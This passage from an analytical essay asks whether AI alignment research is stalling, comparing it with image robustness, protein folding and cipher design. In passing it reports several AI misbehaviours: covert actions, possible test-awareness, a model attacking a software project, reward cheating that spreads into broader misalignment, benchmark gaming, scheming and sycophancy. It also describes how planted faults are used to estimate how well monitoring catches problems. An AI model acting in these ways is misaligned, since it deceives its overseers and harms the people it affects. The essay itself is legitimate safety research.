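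Language models have produced mixed results. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and the training carried over well to unfamiliar tests, though o3's awareness of being tested may explain part of this. Claude Mythos 5 later attacked a real software project, even though Anthropic's tests had shown almost no agentic misalignment in earlier models. Faults can also carry over, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that models that learned to cheat on training tasks have become severely misaligned in other ways.

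Low carry-over wrongly suggests that an approach has reached its limit when the new failures appear only because the model has become more capable. This may explain why later OpenAI models did worse than GPT-5.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's audit. The best control is to run the new test on two versions of the same model, one with the fix and one without.

### Faults become harder to see but not rarer

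Developers can plant known faults in each new model and record what share their usual monitoring finds. Suppose monitoring also finds 40 unplanted faults in one model and 20 in the next. If it catches 80% of the planted faults in the first model but only 40% in the second, both models probably have about 50 unplanted faults.

Another method, which biologists use to count wild animals, compares two independent searches. If the searches find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, the estimated total is

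$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The searches found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. If both searches tend to miss the same faults, the real number is higher.

Anthropic's repeated search for cybersecurity incidents came close to this method. The second, much wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring. But both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts, so they may have missed the same incidents.

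The accidental penalty on Gemini's reasoning is the clearest example of this sign in a language model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is also hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Planted faults that are unusually well hidden can cause a false alarm, because monitoring may still catch most natural faults.

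### Guarantees stay far below measured performance

This gap is easy to measure when both figures exist for the same threat model. For image classifiers with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it has widened since 2020.

Language models have no comparable guarantee of good behavior. Schwinn and colleagues say that most certification methods could not handle large datasets or needed far more computation, and that language models make both problems worse because the models are large and text is complex.

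A persistent gap often gives a false alarm. A verifier can fail to certify a robust network, and engineers in many fields build reliable systems without a complete proof. While the gap remains, researchers cannot rule out worse failures, but such failures may not exist.

### The problem gets easier each time

A field can appear to advance by switching to easier problems. Researchers can guard against this by keeping an old test unchanged and running every new method on it. Image researchers did this better than most, having kept the same 8/255 perturbation limit since 2017. Certified defenses are a partial exception, since they improved fastest at a limit about one twelfth as large.

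Alignment has no fixed test of this kind. In his post on Aligned, Leike says that developers don't need to align superintelligence directly. They can pursue the "so much easier" goal of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. This is a reasonable plan, but reaching the easier goal will count as reaching the original one only if that model then works out how to align superintelligence.

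Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons in its August 2026 report. A new threshold may be better, but applying both the old and new thresholds to the same model would show whether a favorable result comes from the model or from the change in threshold.

Narrowing a problem can also be progress. Lakatos's example was the rule that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equals 2. The rule fails for a picture frame, which has a hole through it. Restricting the rule to solids without holes made it more accurate, and everyone could see what was excluded. Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. recommend narrowing problems in this open way in work on language models.

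### No theory predicts which fix will work

Before each experiment, researchers could write down which fixes they expect to work and how well, then check whether those who use a theory predict the results more accurately than those who don't.

Image research made at least one successful prediction, the one about data. In alignment, Hubinger says that he and his co-authors argued in early 2023 that a model trained only to predict text would probably not develop goals of its own. He says experience since then has largely supported them. This counts as a successful prediction in Lakatos's sense, but predicting where a problem will not arise is less useful than predicting what will fix one. Hubinger thinks developers need much better predictions of how training will affect behavior, because they may eventually have to align a model whose behavior they cannot reliably evaluate.

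The lack of a theory is weak evidence that a research approach has reached its limit, because engineers often find something that works before anyone can explain it, as they did with neural networks.

### Checking that a safety gain is more than a by-product

A safety score can also improve just because models have become more capable. To check for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put all the results on the same scale. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

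Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and compared the rankings. Their measure, Spearman's correlation, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties. Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighbors among four models swap places, the sum is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treat values below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

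| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Developers could therefore raise the first three scores simply by building a more capable model. On the last two tests, more capable models tended to behave worse. The formula can also matter. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for one and 20.1% for the other.

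The 40% cutoff is rough. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true value from about zero to 70%, and models from the same family are not independent evidence. Ren and colleagues also stress that a low correlation does not make a test good.

Resistance to jailbreaks seems to pass the check. In the UK AI Security Institute's data, a science test explained 10% of the variation in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 32%. Apparently nobody has published the same calculation for the audit scores that improved during 2025. Leike's series covers few models, so a correlation would be weak evidence anyway. Comparing versions of one model with and without the safety training would be a better test.

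### What developers have said would count as evidence

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes scenarios ranging from optimistic, in which existing methods are largely sufficient, to pessimistic, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable. It says that failing to develop better safety techniques would be "a key indicator" of the pessimistic scenario, and that better ways of measuring safety would make it possible to convince others.

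This criterion is sensible but vague, since it does not say how many techniques would have to fail or for how long. Anthropic also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that such a scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, good results today are only weak evidence against a pessimistic scenario. Anthropic responded by assuming that the situation might be pessimistic unless there is sufficient evidence that it isn't.

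Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has a scale that compares the possible difficulty of alignment to building a steam engine, running the Apollo program or settling the P versus NP problem. Hubinger uses this scale and thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out Apollo-level difficulty. Transformer reports that Leike, Hubinger and the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt all expect the decisive difficulty to come with systems that surpass people. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that if models start scheming, even measuring alignment will be hard.

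Anthropic's August 2026 report argues partly from experience with earlier models that a severe, unnoticed fault is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make that experience a poor guide.

Cotra wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents. She also says that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or falsify. No company seems to have said in advance which result would make it abandon its approach.

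### The record scored

"Yes" in this table means that the sign was present, which is bad news for the approach.

| Sign | Images, 2018 | Images, 2020 | Images, 2024 | Alignment, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent results stay lower | Yes: seven of nine defenses failed | Yes: all thirteen lost accuracy | Partly: small gap for adversarial training, large for a new idea | Data missing |
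| Rising cost, low ceiling | Data missing | Data missing | Yes for cost; ceiling partly due to the test | Data missing |
| Fixes do not carry over | Yes for most defenses | Yes for most defenses | Partly: 70% under a second limit, against 85% with training for it | Partly: good results on new tests, then new failures |
| Faults harder to see | Yes: gradient masking | Yes: gradient masking | Partly: an addition still misled AutoAttack | Partly: seen in one training run, extent unknown |
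| Guarantees far below results | Yes | Yes: 27 points | Yes: 32 points | Data missing: no guarantees |
| Problem gets easier | Partly: detection replaced correct labeling | No | Partly: certified gains at smaller limits | Partly: an easier interim goal |
| No theory predicts fixes | Data missing | Partly: one prediction came true | Partly: cost forecasts but no new defense | Partly: few tested predictions |

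The measurement signs would have given the earliest warning. Carlini and Wagner had broken ten detectors by 2017, seven years before Carlini's Vienna talk. The warning about the compute required came much later, with the scaling laws of 2024, although the small gains from larger networks were already visible in 2021.

The early warning was right about defenses that masked gradients, but anyone who applied it to the whole field in 2018 would have missed a 30-point gain from adversarial training. Researchers should therefore score each approach separately. For alignment, the main finding is that data are missing. The public record is about two years old, and a table for image robustness would have been nearly empty in 2015, two years after that research began.

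The signs also draw on hindsight about image robustness, so fitting that record is weak evidence that they work in other fields. Two other fields offer only a partial test because both got past their plateaus. They can show where the signs would have raised a false alarm, but not how often the signs correctly identify a real limit.

### Protein structure before AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, teams predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of amino acids that a team places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of their true positions. For the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 30 to 40 between 2006 and 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and its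 second version reached 87 in 2020.

In 2014, protein structure prediction would have shown at least three of the signs. Simulating the physics took enormous amounts of computation for modest gains. Copying the shape of a known related protein worked well but did not work for proteins without one. Theory held that a protein's sequence determines its shape, but this did not show which method would predict that shape.

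Two signs that an approach has reached its limit, inflated scores and undetected errors, were absent because independent assessors compared the teams' predictions with shapes the teams had never seen.

The plateau in protein structure prediction ended when researchers began using evolutionary data. When two amino acids touch and one mutates, the other often changes to compensate, so comparing thousands of related proteins shows which pairs are probably close together. Cheap genetic sequencing provided the protein sequences, and researchers developed statistical methods to separate direct contacts from indirect effects. DeepMind then built neural networks that used this information much better, training them on protein structures that laboratories had collected over decades.

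The three signs correctly indicated that the older methods were reaching their limit, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that the problem itself was unsolvable. The blind test also let everyone recognize the better method as soon as it appeared. Alignment researchers cannot run an equivalent test on work that people cannot judge.

### Ciphers that stopped breaking

Cipher design in the late 1980s resembled research on image robustness in 2018. In 1987, Japanese researchers published FEAL, a cipher that scrambled data in four rounds. Another cryptographer broke it within about a year. The designers doubled the number of rounds, and others broke that version too. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir then found an attack that was faster than trying every key on all versions with up to 31 rounds. FEAL's designers were patching failures after the fact, as happens in what Lakatos called degenerating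 research programs.

Biham and Shamir's method, differential cryptanalysis, tracks how a difference between two inputs spreads through a cipher. If one difference leads to a predictable result often enough, it reveals information about the key. Once designers understood this, they could calculate how well a new cipher would resist the method before anyone attacked it.

The cipher that became AES shows how. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table, and a given difference passes through one table in a chosen way with probability at most $2^{-6}$. Its designers proved that any difference must pass through at least 25 tables in four rounds. With the usual assumption that the steps act independently, the probability of any one path is at most

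$$\left(2^{-6}\right)^{25} = 2^{-150}$$

An attacker has only $2^{128}$ possible inputs to try, so even four rounds of AES leave too little to exploit, and the full cipher uses at least ten. The calculation covers only this kind of attack, though a similar one covers the other main kind known at the time. Even so, it gives designers a theory for predicting which ciphers will withstand attack, and FEAL's designers had no such theory.

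Incentives also changed. The US standards agency chose AES in 2000 from fifteen candidates in an open competition, which gave rival teams a strong incentive to break each other's designs. The teams had full details of those designs. This followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which Schwinn and colleagues summarize as the rule that security should not depend on secrecy. Image researchers adopted the same rule when they gave attackers full access to their models, but companies keep many of the safeguards around their language models secret.

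Cipher designers had more freedom than image or alignment researchers have. A cipher only has to scramble data in a way that the key can reverse, so its designers can choose almost any function that is easy to analyze. They can also add rounds, which slows the cipher a little but usually makes attacks much harder. A classifier has to recognize objects and a language model has to be useful, so their developers cannot choose a function for its security alone.
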